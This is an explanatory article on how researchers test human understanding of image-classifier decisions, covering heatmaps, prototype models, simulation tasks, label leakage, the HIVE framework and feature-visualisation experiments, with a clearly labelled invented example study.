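# Experimental designs for testing human understanding of vision-model decisions

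## What the studies test and what they are made of

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, with a confidence score. Many classifiers are accurate, but even the engineers who build them usually cannot say in plain terms why a photograph got a particular label. Researchers in explainable AI try to explain these decisions, and some of them test the explanations on people. They show participants some of a classifier's labels, usually with an explanation, and measure how well the participants can then predict or judge what the classifier does.

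### What a classifier outputs

Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights on images that people have labelled, until the outputs mostly match the labels. Given a new image, the network computes a score $s_k$ for each label $k$ on its list. A standard formula, $p_k = e^{s_k} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, turns the scores into confidences, which are positive and add up to 1. The label with the highest confidence is the classifier's decision. For a photograph of a dog, the confidence might be 0.81 for "basset hound", with most of the remaining 0.19 on "bloodhound".

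A classifier's decisions include its mistakes. If it labels a bloodhound "basset hound", a participant who predicted that answer has understood the classifier correctly.

This output does not explain the model's decision. In a very small model, the weights can be the explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses the example $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where the two weights show how much each input matters. ResNet-50, a network common in these studies, has about 25 million weights. Anyone with the file can read them all, but what any one weight does depends on a great many others. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a limiting case, in which handing over all the parameters would be a perfectly faithful explanation that nobody could follow. A simplified explanation is easier to understand but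 may be wrong about the model, so a useful one has to fall somewhere between the two.

### What researchers show people

In these experiments, an explanation is anything researchers show a person to convey why the model made its decision. The most studied kind is the heatmap (also called an attribution or saliency map), an overlay marking the image regions that counted most. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives the example of a cat photograph with the ears highlighted, from which a viewer concludes that the ears drove the label "cat". The simplest method calculates how much the label's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, does the same calculation for a late layer of the network, where each position corresponds to a sizeable patch of the image, so its heatmaps show coarse blobs.

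Researchers can also leave the image unmarked and show others like it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), participants saw a plate of food beside four others that an AI supposedly grouped with it, and had to work out whether the AI would judge the plate to be above a certain fat content. The AI was simulated. With a real network, researchers usually show the training images that produce activity inside it most similar to the activity the original image produces.

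Prototypes look much like nearest examples, but the model computes its decision from them. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested one such model, ProtoPNet. During training on bird photographs, ProtoPNet learns ten small image patches for each of 200 species. It then compares regions of a new photograph with these patches and picks the species with the highest weighted sum of similarities. A participant might see a wing in the new photograph paired with a wing from a training image. The full display for one decision has ten such pairs, with heatmaps, scores and weights, but Kim and colleagues removed most of this after pilot studies.

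Other explanations describe part of the network rather than a single decision. A feature is a pattern inside the network that some images activate strongly, and researchers read it from one unit or from a learned combination of units. An optimisation program makes a synthetic feature visualisation by adjusting the pixels of an artificial image until the feature responds as strongly as possible. The resulting image can mislead people about what the feature normally responds to. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example from Ferenc Huszár in which the program may produce a plain grey square for a unit that responds to images of random static.

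Concepts attach a human meaning to a feature. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes two features learned from the activity of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, on bird photographs. One responded to leafless branches and the other to bodies of water. Neither branches nor water is part of a bird, so a person checking a bird classifier would want to know about such features.

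### From pictures and ratings to tests

For a long time, the main evidence that an explanation method worked was a handful of examples in the paper that introduced it. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that presented new explanation methods at leading computer science conferences. One in three offered only such examples, and one in five tested the method with users.

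Researchers who pick their own examples can pick flattering ones, deliberately or not. Leavitt and Morcos add that a striking picture makes people feel they understand the model, whether or not it represents the model faithfully. Adebayo and colleagues provided the most direct evidence for this worry. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs, replaced its weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output end, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. A heatmap that depends on what the network learned should change substantially. Those from one method, Guided Backpropagation, did not change at all. With two others, the outline of a small bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. An edge detector, which involves no trained network, produced very similar pictures. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, so the problem does not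 apply to all heatmaps, but a person judging by eye could have approved a heatmap of a network that had lost what it had learned.

Even when a heatmap method is faithful, a viewer cannot confirm this by looking at the heatmap. Suppose a heatmap for the label "wolf" highlights the snow behind the animal. Either the heatmap method has failed, or the classifier relies on the snow. Nauta and colleagues point out that visual inspection cannot distinguish the two.

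Users' satisfaction with an explanation is a different measure from how much it helps them. When Buçinca and colleagues had participants judge fat content with an AI's advice, participants caught the AI's errors better when they saw similar plates, yet they preferred and trusted the version that listed ingredients. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used text and tables rather than images, and found no sign that users' ratings of an explanation predicted how much it helped them anticipate the model's behaviour. Kim and colleagues found that participants tended to believe explained decisions even when the decisions were wrong.

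The alternative had been on the table since 2017. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that evaluation rested on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They accepted this as a reasonable first check, but it gave no way to compare methods or to tell when a finding would generalise. They proposed three levels of evaluation:

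- Application-grounded evaluation puts the explanation in front of the people it is for, doing their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one, so that lay people can take part.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few inputs a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once human experiments had validated the type of model in question.

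Online experiments in which lay people study an image classifier belong to the human-grounded level, for which Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three tasks. In a forced choice, a person must pick from a fixed set of options, here the better of two explanations, so blind guessing succeeds half the time. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input and its output and says what would have to change to produce a different output. Because creative answers are laborious to collect at scale, Hase and Bansal reversed this last task. Their participants saw an altered version of a known input and predicted the model's output for it, which is easier to score.

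Most papers on explainable AI don't test their methods with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could confirm a human study in only 128 of them, or 0.7%. Many of those studies only asked participants whether the method seemed explainable. The 0.7% figure is probably too low, because the search caught only papers that mentioned human testing in the title or abstract. Nauta and colleagues, who read papers from top conferences, counted one in five. Forward simulation is still in use. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants used heatmaps to predict how an AI would classify time-series plots, and the researchers varied the heatmaps' accuracy in four steps.

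### The three standard benchmarks

Such a test needs images with known labels. Most researchers take them from a standard benchmark, a public labelled collection that many papers reuse.

ImageNet is the largest of the three datasets that matter most here. The full collection holds about 14 million images, but "ImageNet" in these studies normally means the version for the 2012 recognition contest, which Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k* page describes as the most commonly used subset. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that this version has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and search engines and had crowd workers vote on whether each one showed the intended object. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found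 five wrong labels. Each image has one label, even if it shows several things. The classes cover everyday objects, vehicles and animals, including 120 dog breeds.

CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, mostly North American according to TensorFlow, split almost equally between training and testing. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, notes that some pairs of species, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers. Crowd workers marked the position of 15 body parts in each image and answered questions covering 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the belly is a given colour. Researchers can use these attributes as a ready-made set of concepts.

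Stanford Dogs contains 20,580 images of 120 dog breeds. Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues took all the images from ImageNet, as described in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*. TensorFlow splits them into 12,000 for training and 8,580 for testing. Many of the photos were taken indoors or include people, so the backgrounds vary more than in most animal collections.

The collections overlap. Caltech warns on its download page that CUB shares images with ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of the images in the CUB test set. This concern is greater for Stanford Dogs.

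### The parts of a study

Suppose a team plans a "hound study" to find out whether heatmaps help people understand how a classifier tells basset hounds from bloodhounds, two breeds with similar faces and different colouring. The study and its numbers are invented. The team has to settle seven things before recruiting anyone.

1. The model is a ResNet-50 that the team trained on the Stanford Dogs training images alone. They could have used a foundation model instead, meaning a vision network pretrained on very large, broad data and reused for many tasks, such as CLIP or DINOv2.
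2. The dataset is Stanford Dogs. The team could also have built its own, with a planted shortcut: a misleading cue, say a red collar on every basset hound, that tells them in advance what the model relies on.
3. The rule for picking images is to draw at random from test photographs that the classifier gave one of the two labels, until half the chosen decisions are right and half are wrong. Twelve become reference images, which participants study, and twenty become query images, on which the team tests them.
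4. The explanation is a Grad-CAM heatmap on each reference image.
5. The task is forward simulation with a forced choice. Participants study the reference images with the classifier's decisions, then predict "basset hound" or "bloodhound" for each query image. Query images carry no heatmap, because a heatmap can give the answer away.
6. The baseline is the score that people reach without the explanation under test. A separate group sees the same reference images and decisions with no heatmaps.
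7. The participants are 200 adults whom the team recruits online, 100 in each group. Their prior knowledge is whatever they know about dogs before they learn anything about the model. A breeder who named the true breed every time would score exactly 50%, no better than a coin, because half the decisions are wrong.

If the baseline group predicts 60% of the decisions correctly and the heatmap group 66%, the team can report a gain of six percentage points. Colin and colleagues would instead divide the accuracy of people who trained with explanations by the accuracy of people who trained without them, which gives 0.66 / 0.60 = 1.10. A ratio of 1 means the explanation made no difference.

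That ratio varied between their own experiments. Averaged over three rounds of training and testing, Grad-CAM heatmaps scored 1.34 when participants predicted the decisions of a classifier that separated huskies from wolves by the image backgrounds. They scored 0.90 with kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, where no heatmap method did reliably better than the baseline. The network, dataset and animals all differed, so the comparison alone does not establish which of them changed the score.

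## Tasks that ask people to predict a decision, and tasks that ask something else

In the hound study, participants predict which label the classifier will give a new photograph. The team could have used the same photographs and heatmaps to ask participants whether a label was right, which animal a highlighted patch belonged to, or how far they trusted the system. Researchers have used all of these questions to argue that an explanation works, and they sometimes use the same name for different tasks. The quickest way to tell the tasks apart is to check which answer counts as correct.

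### Seven tasks and their answers

Let $x$ be an image, $f(x)$ the classifier's decision on it, $E(x)$ the explanation of that decision, and $y$ the true label.

In forward simulation, the score is the share of query images $x$ for which the participant's prediction equals $f(x)$, regardless of $y$. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees $x$, $f(x)$ and $E(x)$, then tries to predict $f(x')$ for an altered version $x'$. For example, the hound team could show a photograph that the classifier labelled "basset hound", then the same photograph with the dog's white patches recoloured brown. Participants who think the classifier relies on colouring should expect the label to change, and those who think it relies on ear shape should not.

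| Task | Question in the hound study | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Which label will the classifier give this new photograph? | $f(x)$ |
| Counterfactual simulation | Which label will it give the recoloured version? | $f(x')$ |
| Judging the decision | The classifier chose "basset hound". Is that right? | Yes if $f(x) = y$, otherwise no |
| Picking the right prediction | Here are heatmaps for four possible breeds. Which breed is correct? | $y$ |
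| Naming the cue | What does the classifier go by? | The cue that researchers know it uses |
| Recognition | Here is the highlighted part of a photograph. What is the animal? | $y$ |
| Rating trust | How far do you trust this classifier? | None |

A dog breeder who knows nothing about the classifier can do well at recognition, at judging whether its decisions are correct and at picking the right breed, because all three only require knowing the dog's true breed. The breeder can also do well at forward simulation if the classifier is accurate, unless researchers balance right and wrong decisions, as the hound team did.

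### Why some studies hide the explanation during the test

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of forward simulation, people see the explanation of the output they must predict, and Hase and Bansal object that many explanations reveal that output. LIME, one of the methods they tested, fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around a single input and lists the words or variables with the largest weights. It also prints the predicted probability, so participants only have to read the answer from it. This problem, called label leakage, occurs when the explanation $E(x)$ reveals the output $f(x)$ without conveying anything about how the model reached it.

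A worthless heatmap method might highlight the top left corner whenever the classifier outputs "basset hound" and the bottom right corner whenever it outputs "bloodhound". Participants would learn this pattern after a few reference images. If the query images also had heatmaps, everyone would score 100%, even on images the classifier got wrong, without learning anything about ears or colouring. Without heatmaps on the query images, scores would fall to the baseline.

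Real heatmaps leak the label less obviously. If a photograph contains a dog and a sofa, a heatmap concentrated on the sofa suggests the label "sofa". This hint is partly a leak and partly true information about what the classifier used, and a test with visible heatmaps cannot separate the two. Colin and colleagues avoided the problem by showing explanations only during participants' training.

In 2020, Hase and Bansal ran what they describe as the first simulation tests, in which people predict a model's output, to isolate the effect of explanations. They tested 32 undergraduates in person on two networks, one that classified movie review excerpts as positive or negative and one that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with their true labels and the network's outputs, then predicted the output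 for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. Correct and incorrect outputs were equally common, and participants had to answer every item.

Across the forward and counterfactual tests combined, LIME raised accuracy on the personal records by 11.25 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. On the reviews, it raised accuracy by 0.99 points, from about 63%. The 95% margins of error were around nine points in both cases, so only the gain on the records is distinguishable from zero. None of the other four methods produced a clear gain on either kind of data. Hase and Bansal credit any improvement to the explanations alone, but participants also saw the same examples twice, and no group repeated the test without explanations. Practice probably added little, since most of the changes were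 close to zero.

A likely reason the results differ between personal records and reviews is that every record has the same variables. A participant who learns that one variable has a large weight can use that knowledge on the next record, but the decisive word in one review may never appear in another. Photographs are more like reviews in this respect, so the success with records gives little reason to be optimistic about heatmaps.

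When the explanation is hidden, participants must remember what they learned, which some told Hase and Bansal was hard. In counterfactual simulation, the explanation can stay on screen because it belongs to the original input, whose output the participant already knows. Knowing that output did not reveal the answer in Hase and Bansal's test, because the altered input had an even chance of getting the same output. One item began with the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the network had classed as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny" and "moment", the two words to which LIME gave positive weight. Three of six answers were right before participants saw the explanations, and five of six were right afterwards. Explanations that pointed to a similar training example raised accuracy by 9.53 points on counterfactual tests but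 made no clear difference on forward tests. Hase and Bansal suggest that such explanations may help only when people see them beside the input.

Leaving heatmaps visible does not guarantee a high score. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested forward simulation only on errors. They gave online workers ImageNet photographs that a classifier had got wrong. Workers saw the true label, so they could not answer by naming the object. They had to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options, with the other four chosen at random from the remaining ImageNet labels. Some workers also saw five heatmaps per image, made with three different methods.

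The heatmaps made people worse at guessing. In Shen and Huang's first experiment, workers were right 73% of the time with heatmaps and 81% without. However, the two conditions used different photographs, and the group without heatmaps happened to get more cases in which the classifier had confused two similar-looking things, which were the easiest to guess. The second experiment is better evidence because it used the same 200 new photographs in both conditions, with different workers in each. Workers were right 63% of the time with heatmaps and 73% without.

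They also sorted the errors by probable cause. In the second experiment, when the classifier had confused similar-looking things, workers' accuracy fell from 84% without heatmaps to 66% with them. When the classifier had apparently relied on the setting, such as labelling a bathroom with no shower curtain "shower curtain", accuracy fell from 59% to 41%, though on only 18 images. When it had used only part of the object or a different object in the picture, accuracy was slightly higher with heatmaps, but the difference could be due to chance.

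The random options probably explain much of this. The label that resembles the pictured object stands out among four unrelated ones, so a worker who knows nothing about the classifier can get most items right. Workers scored 73% without heatmaps, compared with the 20% expected from blind guessing. Seeing five heatmaps may have distracted people from a strategy that already worked. The result is therefore good evidence that these heatmaps did not help with this question, but weaker evidence that they would harm people who had to choose between several plausible errors.

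### Does predicting a model mean understanding it?

Hase and Bansal value the ability to predict a model because it "indicates that a person understands why a model produces the outputs it does". Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A participant predicts the classifier's decisions on new images better than people can without the explanation.
2. The participant did not get the answers by luck, by knowing the objects, or by reading them off the display.
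3. So the participant has some rule in mind that yields the classifier's decisions on the tested images.
4. That rule would also yield its decisions on other images.
5. Anyone with such a rule understands why the classifier decides as it does.

Premise 2 fails for the heatmap that encodes the label in a corner, because participants can get the answers from the display. Researchers can fix this by hiding heatmaps at test time, and they can address participants' knowledge of the objects by balancing right and wrong decisions. The last two premises are harder to ensure, because a participant's rule can work on every query image and still be wrong about the model.

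*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that this happens, although its algorithms ranked social media posts and did not classify images. The researchers assigned each of 1,250 people in the United States to one of 25 ranking algorithms. Some were trivial, such as putting the most liked post first, and others used large language models. Participants saw a feed of political posts in ranked order, practised with feedback, and then predicted without feedback which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They also described in their own words how they thought the algorithm worked. Two of the researchers graded each description from 0 (no real match with the true rule) to 3 (a complete match).

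People who described the rule more accurately also tended to predict more accurately. Those whose description matched the rule completely predicted 97.5% of the rankings correctly, while those whose description did not match at all averaged 55%, where guessing would give 50%. But 8% of all participants scored 80% or more with a description that matched the rule poorly or not at all. Luck can explain few of these scores, because someone guessing on the 30 questions covered by the bonus scheme would score 80% or more less than once in a thousand attempts.

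In a study by Popowski and colleagues, one woman ranked the post with fewer words first and was right 87% of the time, although her algorithm combined likes, retweets and views and ignored length. Two people whose algorithm counted words such as "I" and "my" made nearly perfect predictions by ranking posts that were 15, 16 or 17 days old lower. Their rules worked because the feature they had noticed was correlated, in this set of posts, with the feature the algorithm used. In the most extreme case, the algorithm ranked posts by likes, but ranking by replies, by retweets or by views gave the same answer on every pair the researchers checked, so prediction scores could not have distinguished people who had the right rule from people who had the wrong one.

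Photographs contain many such coincidences. If most of the basset hounds in the hound study stand on grass, a participant who thinks the classifier responds to grass will predict as well as one who correctly thinks it responds to colouring. Researchers can distinguish these participants by including query images for which the two rules give different predictions, such as a basset hound on a carpet. Counterfactual simulation can do this more directly because the researchers choose what to alter, but they still have to think of the rival rule beforehand.

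People can sometimes predict a classifier's decisions using a wrong rule, and how much this matters depends on why they need to understand the classifier. Popowski and colleagues claim only to measure predictive understanding, and they point out that people can use a refrigerator's controls without knowing how it cools. A wrong rule that predicts well may be enough for a user who wants to know what a classifier will do with ordinary photographs. It is not enough for an engineer who wants to know when the classifier will fail, because failures tend to occur when an image has only one of two features that usually appear together. A high forward-simulation score is therefore evidence that people can predict decisions on images like the ones tested, but showing that they understand the classifier's reasons takes more evidence.

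A low score is also ambiguous, because the participant may have no idea how the model works or may have the right idea but be unable to apply it. In the feed experiment, people who had found the rule rarely had trouble applying it, but a visual rule such as "long ears relative to the head" could be harder to apply to a photograph.

### Naming the cue

Popowski and colleagues could identify the people who predicted well for the wrong reasons only because the study also asked for a description. A correct description shows that a person has identified what the model uses, which prediction alone cannot show. But it does not show that the person could say what the model will do when two cues conflict, or how strong a cue has to be to affect the decision. Many participants in the feed experiment listed several features without saying how the algorithm combined them, so their accounts were hard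 to refute and of little use for prediction.

Someone can also name the right cue by default. Among participants whose algorithm did not depend on likes, views or other signs of popularity, 44% still said that it did. Some participants who correctly gave that answer would presumably have given it anyway. The equivalent in a vision study might be "it looks at the animal's face", and researchers need to know how often people say this before seeing any explanation.

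The larger difficulty is grading the answers. Popowski and colleagues could grade descriptions because they had written the algorithms. Nobody knows every cue an ordinary image classifier uses, so researchers who want to use this task usually have to plant a cue themselves.

### Judging a decision and picking the right one: HIVE

HIVE, the test framework from Kim and colleagues, starts from a different situation. A person using a classifier sees its decision with an explanation and wants to know whether to accept it. The person can already see the decision, so they need a way to catch errors rather than a way to predict what the classifier will decide.

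Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 950 online participants, 50 in each study. They tested Grad-CAM heatmaps, ProtoPNet, and two other models built to be interpretable, BagNet and ProtoTree. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image, which produces a heatmap for each label as part of its computation. Like ProtoPNet, ProtoTree compares regions with learned patches, but it does so in a series of steps, each determining the next, until it reaches a label. The studies used photographs from CUB for all four methods and also from ImageNet for Grad-CAM and BagNet.

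In the agreement task, participants saw one decision with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the decision was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible labels side by side and picked the label they thought was correct, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues made the distinction task their main one because a person who tends to believe any explained decision cannot say yes to all four.

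| | Believed, when the decision was right | Believed, when it was wrong | Picked the correct label, when the decision was right | Picked the correct label, when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| CUB, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| CUB, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| CUB, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |
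| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

Participants believed 67.2% of the wrong bird identifications that came with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and only slightly more of the right ones. On an even mix of right and wrong decisions, they would judge about 53% correctly, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Success at judging decisions would show that people can use an explanation to catch mistakes, whether or not they know how the classifier works, although a bird expert could succeed without an explanation.

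For Grad-CAM and BagNet, participants in the distinction studies also had to say which of the four labels the classifier had chosen. On birds that the classifier got wrong, Grad-CAM users identified its choice 53.6% of the time and the correct species 26.4% of the time. The same people looking at the same heatmaps therefore had some idea of what the classifier had chosen but almost none of whether it was right. If a paper reported only one of these numbers, readers' impression of Grad-CAM would depend heavily on which one it was.

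The BagNet results show that people can miss a model's answer even when the display leaks it. BagNet always chooses the label whose heatmap has the most evidence, so a participant only has to find the reddest of four heatmaps. On birds, participants identified BagNet's choice for 50.4% of its correct decisions and 30.0% of its incorrect ones. The heatmaps of the leading candidates looked too similar for people to tell them apart.

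Kim and colleagues left out the names of the candidate labels so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Anyone shown a photograph of a teapot and four heatmaps titled "teapot", "violin", "goldfish" and "tractor" would pick the teapot and ignore the heatmaps. Kim and colleagues also hid each photograph's true label, because a real user would not have it.

Kim and colleagues did test the effect of revealing the true label of the ImageNet photographs, since a photograph with several objects can be ambiguous. On photographs that the classifier got right, the share of correct picks fell from 51.2% to 49.2% with Grad-CAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet. They suggest that a label may draw people towards the heatmap that best covers the named object, which may not be the heatmap for the correct label. But with 50 participants per study, each of these averages has a standard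 error of around four points, so the drops may be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't show what would have happened if the four candidates had been named, which is what would cause the leak.

Because the names were hidden, a control group without explanations would have had no basis for answering, so Kim and colleagues compared every score with chance. This works for the distinction task, but it doesn't show how often people in the agreement task would have believed the classifier without an explanation. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust. Their results show that people trusted wrong decisions that came with explanations, but not that the explanations caused the trust.

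The ProtoTree for birds needed a further compromise because its 511 decision points and paths of up to ten steps overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Participants in the main study saw the model's path up to the last two steps, then took those steps themselves by judging whether each patch was present in the photograph, which led them to one of four species. They picked the right one 33.8% of the time, although 86.5% of answers about a simple practice tree were correct, so unfamiliarity with decision trees was not the main obstacle. The similarity judgements were a more likely cause, because people's ratings of how well a patch matched the photograph had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's own scores.

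### The objection that HIVE does not follow how prototype models decide

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argue that this kind of simplification makes HIVE unsuitable for models such as ProtoPNet. Participants in HIVE saw the patches sorted by species, without the similarity scores that the model's choice depends on. Davoodi and colleagues accept HIVE's tasks for ProtoTree, however, because participants in those tasks follow the same tree as the model.

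In one test, participants saw the ten patches that matched a photograph most strongly, in order of strength and with relative scores. Each patch had a number for its species or car model, and participants guessed which number the classifier had chosen. They were right 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet and between 85% and 93% of the time for three related models. For ProtoPool, whose patches can each belong to several classes, they were right 48.8% of the time.

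The objection is fair, because HIVE's 54.5% for ProtoPNet measures what people can do with the matched patches alone, and they might have done better with a fuller display. But the 96% has a leakage problem. Every patch has a class number beside it, so a participant can pick the number that appears most often near the top of the list without looking at any pictures. Davoodi and colleagues directed participants to the numbers in their instructions. They also kept only photographs for which the ten patches were enough to reproduce the model's decision, which makes counting more reliable.

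Another of their experiments suggests that the pictures contributed little. When people judged whether a ProtoPNet patch and the matching region of the photograph showed the same thing, they accepted only 40.4% of the pairs. So participants could follow how ProtoPNet adds up its evidence but often could not see why something counted as evidence. This is compatible with HIVE's results and does not affect its findings on Grad-CAM, BagNet and ProtoTree.

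### Recognising an object from its highlighted part

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) use the name "forward simulation" for a task that asked people to identify an object, not to predict the model's decision. Their paper, *MorphoSHAP*, introduces a method that divides an image into shapes, such as circles and elongated regions, and estimates how much each one contributed to the decision. They tested it with 43 people and 150 ImageNet photographs. Participants saw a heatmap and a version of the photograph with everything masked except the most important region, which had the same area for every method. The question was "What is this object?", and the correct answer was the true label.

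Participants recognised the object in 91.7% of trials with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, and 85.6% and 81.6% with two other methods. These scores show that the highlighted regions usually contained enough of the object for a person to identify it, but not that the classifier used those regions. A program that outlined the main object in every photograph, without using any classifier, would also score very well.

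The task can penalise a faithful explanation. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise basset hounds by their red collars. A faithful heatmap would highlight the collar, and participants who saw only a strip of red leather could not identify the animal. They would do far better with a misleading heatmap that highlighted the dog's head.

Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, come close to saying this about their own experiment. They gradually uncovered 102 photographs, starting with the pixels that an explanation method ranked as most important, while participants typed guesses. For comparison, they also used rankings from a game in which people had marked the most informative parts. Participants eventually recognised the object in 81% of rounds with the human rankings and in 75% to 88% with the three explanation methods, although the method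 with the highest score also revealed the most pixels. The regions the methods ranked highly often had little in common with the ones people had marked. Dawoud and colleagues warn that showing only the top 10 to 15% of pixels may hide "Clever Hans" behaviour, in which a model gets the right answer from an accidental cue, like the horse of that name that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

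### Rating trust and preference

After each recognition trial, Prabhakaran and colleagues showed participants the full photograph and its true label and asked which heatmap gave the clearest and most accurate explanation. Participants chose MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%, although they had recognised slightly more objects with Grad-CAM. They could only judge how well each heatmap matched their own idea of the object.

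Ratings measure what people would accept or choose to use. Kim and colleagues asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to the model they had just used. On average, participants wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving. They were willing to give up accuracy for explanations that had mostly failed to help them spot errors. They rated their own understanding at 3.8 on average after finishing the task, close to the level labelled "good", and at 3.5 after seeing their scores.

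## Tests of what a single feature responds to

Some researchers ask people what makes a single feature inside the network respond, rather than asking them to predict the network's label. In the hound study, they might pick a feature that responds to drooping ears, show participants photographs that activate it strongly, and ask which of two new photographs would activate it more.

### From a feature to a decision

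One reason to test people's understanding of single features is that some explanations describe only features. A synthetic feature visualisation shows what activates one part of the network, so a test of final decisions would measure its value only indirectly. Another reason is that networks reuse features. A feature for drooping ears can contribute to the scores of many dog breeds, so a person who understands it has learned something about all of those decisions.

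The link between features and decisions is simplest at the end of the network. In many classifiers, including ResNet-50, the score for label $k$ is a weighted sum of the features in the last layer before the output:

$$s_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\,a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is how strongly the image activates feature $j$, $w_{kj}$ is that feature's weight for label $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. Whether the classifier prefers "basset hound" to "bloodhound" depends on the difference between their scores, and feature $j$ contributes $(w_{\text{basset},j} - w_{\text{bloodhound},j})\,a_j$ to that difference. If a feature that responds to drooping ears has the same weight for both breeds, a participant can predict its activation perfectly and still not know which breed the classifier will choose.

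Understanding a feature therefore helps a person understand a decision only if the feature's weight differs between the competing labels. The person must also know how the feature behaves on ordinary photographs, including those that activate it only moderately, and what the other important features contribute, since the score adds them all together. Features in earlier layers are even harder to relate to a decision, because their effect passes through more arithmetic before reaching the score.

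*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work suggesting that the units that are easiest for people to understand matter less to the network than other units.

### One trial, step by step

Borowski and colleagues ran what they describe as the first test of how well people predict activity in the middle of a network. They used InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Each unit they tested is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image, and they averaged its output over all positions to get one activation per photograph. A trial with real photographs works as follows:

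1. The researchers compute the unit's activation for all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and rank them.
2. They take nine reference images from the top of the ranking and nine from the bottom. The participant sees both sets, one on each side of the screen.
3. Two query images appear in the middle, one from each end of the ranking.
4. The participant picks the query image that they think also activates the unit strongly, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. The screen then shows the correct answer.

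Participants who guess are right half the time. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) defines a unit's score as the share of participants who choose correctly. The task needs no technical knowledge, and Borowski and colleagues told lay participants only that a computer program had favourite images.

The experiment tested whether synthetic visualisations help. In one condition, all the reference images were synthetic, made with a popular optimisation method that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017. In another, they were real photographs, a simple baseline that the researchers expected the synthetic images to beat. The query images were always photographs. Ten people who knew about such networks judged 45 units in each condition. They were right 92% of the time with real photographs, 82% with synthetic images and close to 50%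 with no reference images.

Participants also did better with photographs than with synthetic images in a second experiment with 23 people, 13 of them without expertise. With a single strongly activating reference image, they scored 73% with photographs and 64% with synthetic images. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they scored 91% and 72%. Experts did no better than lay people. Units whose visualisations looked especially clear were at most slightly easier for participants than randomly chosen ones, so flattering examples in publications probably don't explain much of the success. The same research group later repeated the comparison online with 260 people, who scored 84% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images.

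These scores are close to the highest that participants could reach using reference images. Borowski and colleagues chose query images from opposite extremes of activation, and pairs with more similar activations would be harder. Some participants also worked by elimination, choosing the other query image when one resembled the weak reference images. This can raise the real guessing rate above 50%.

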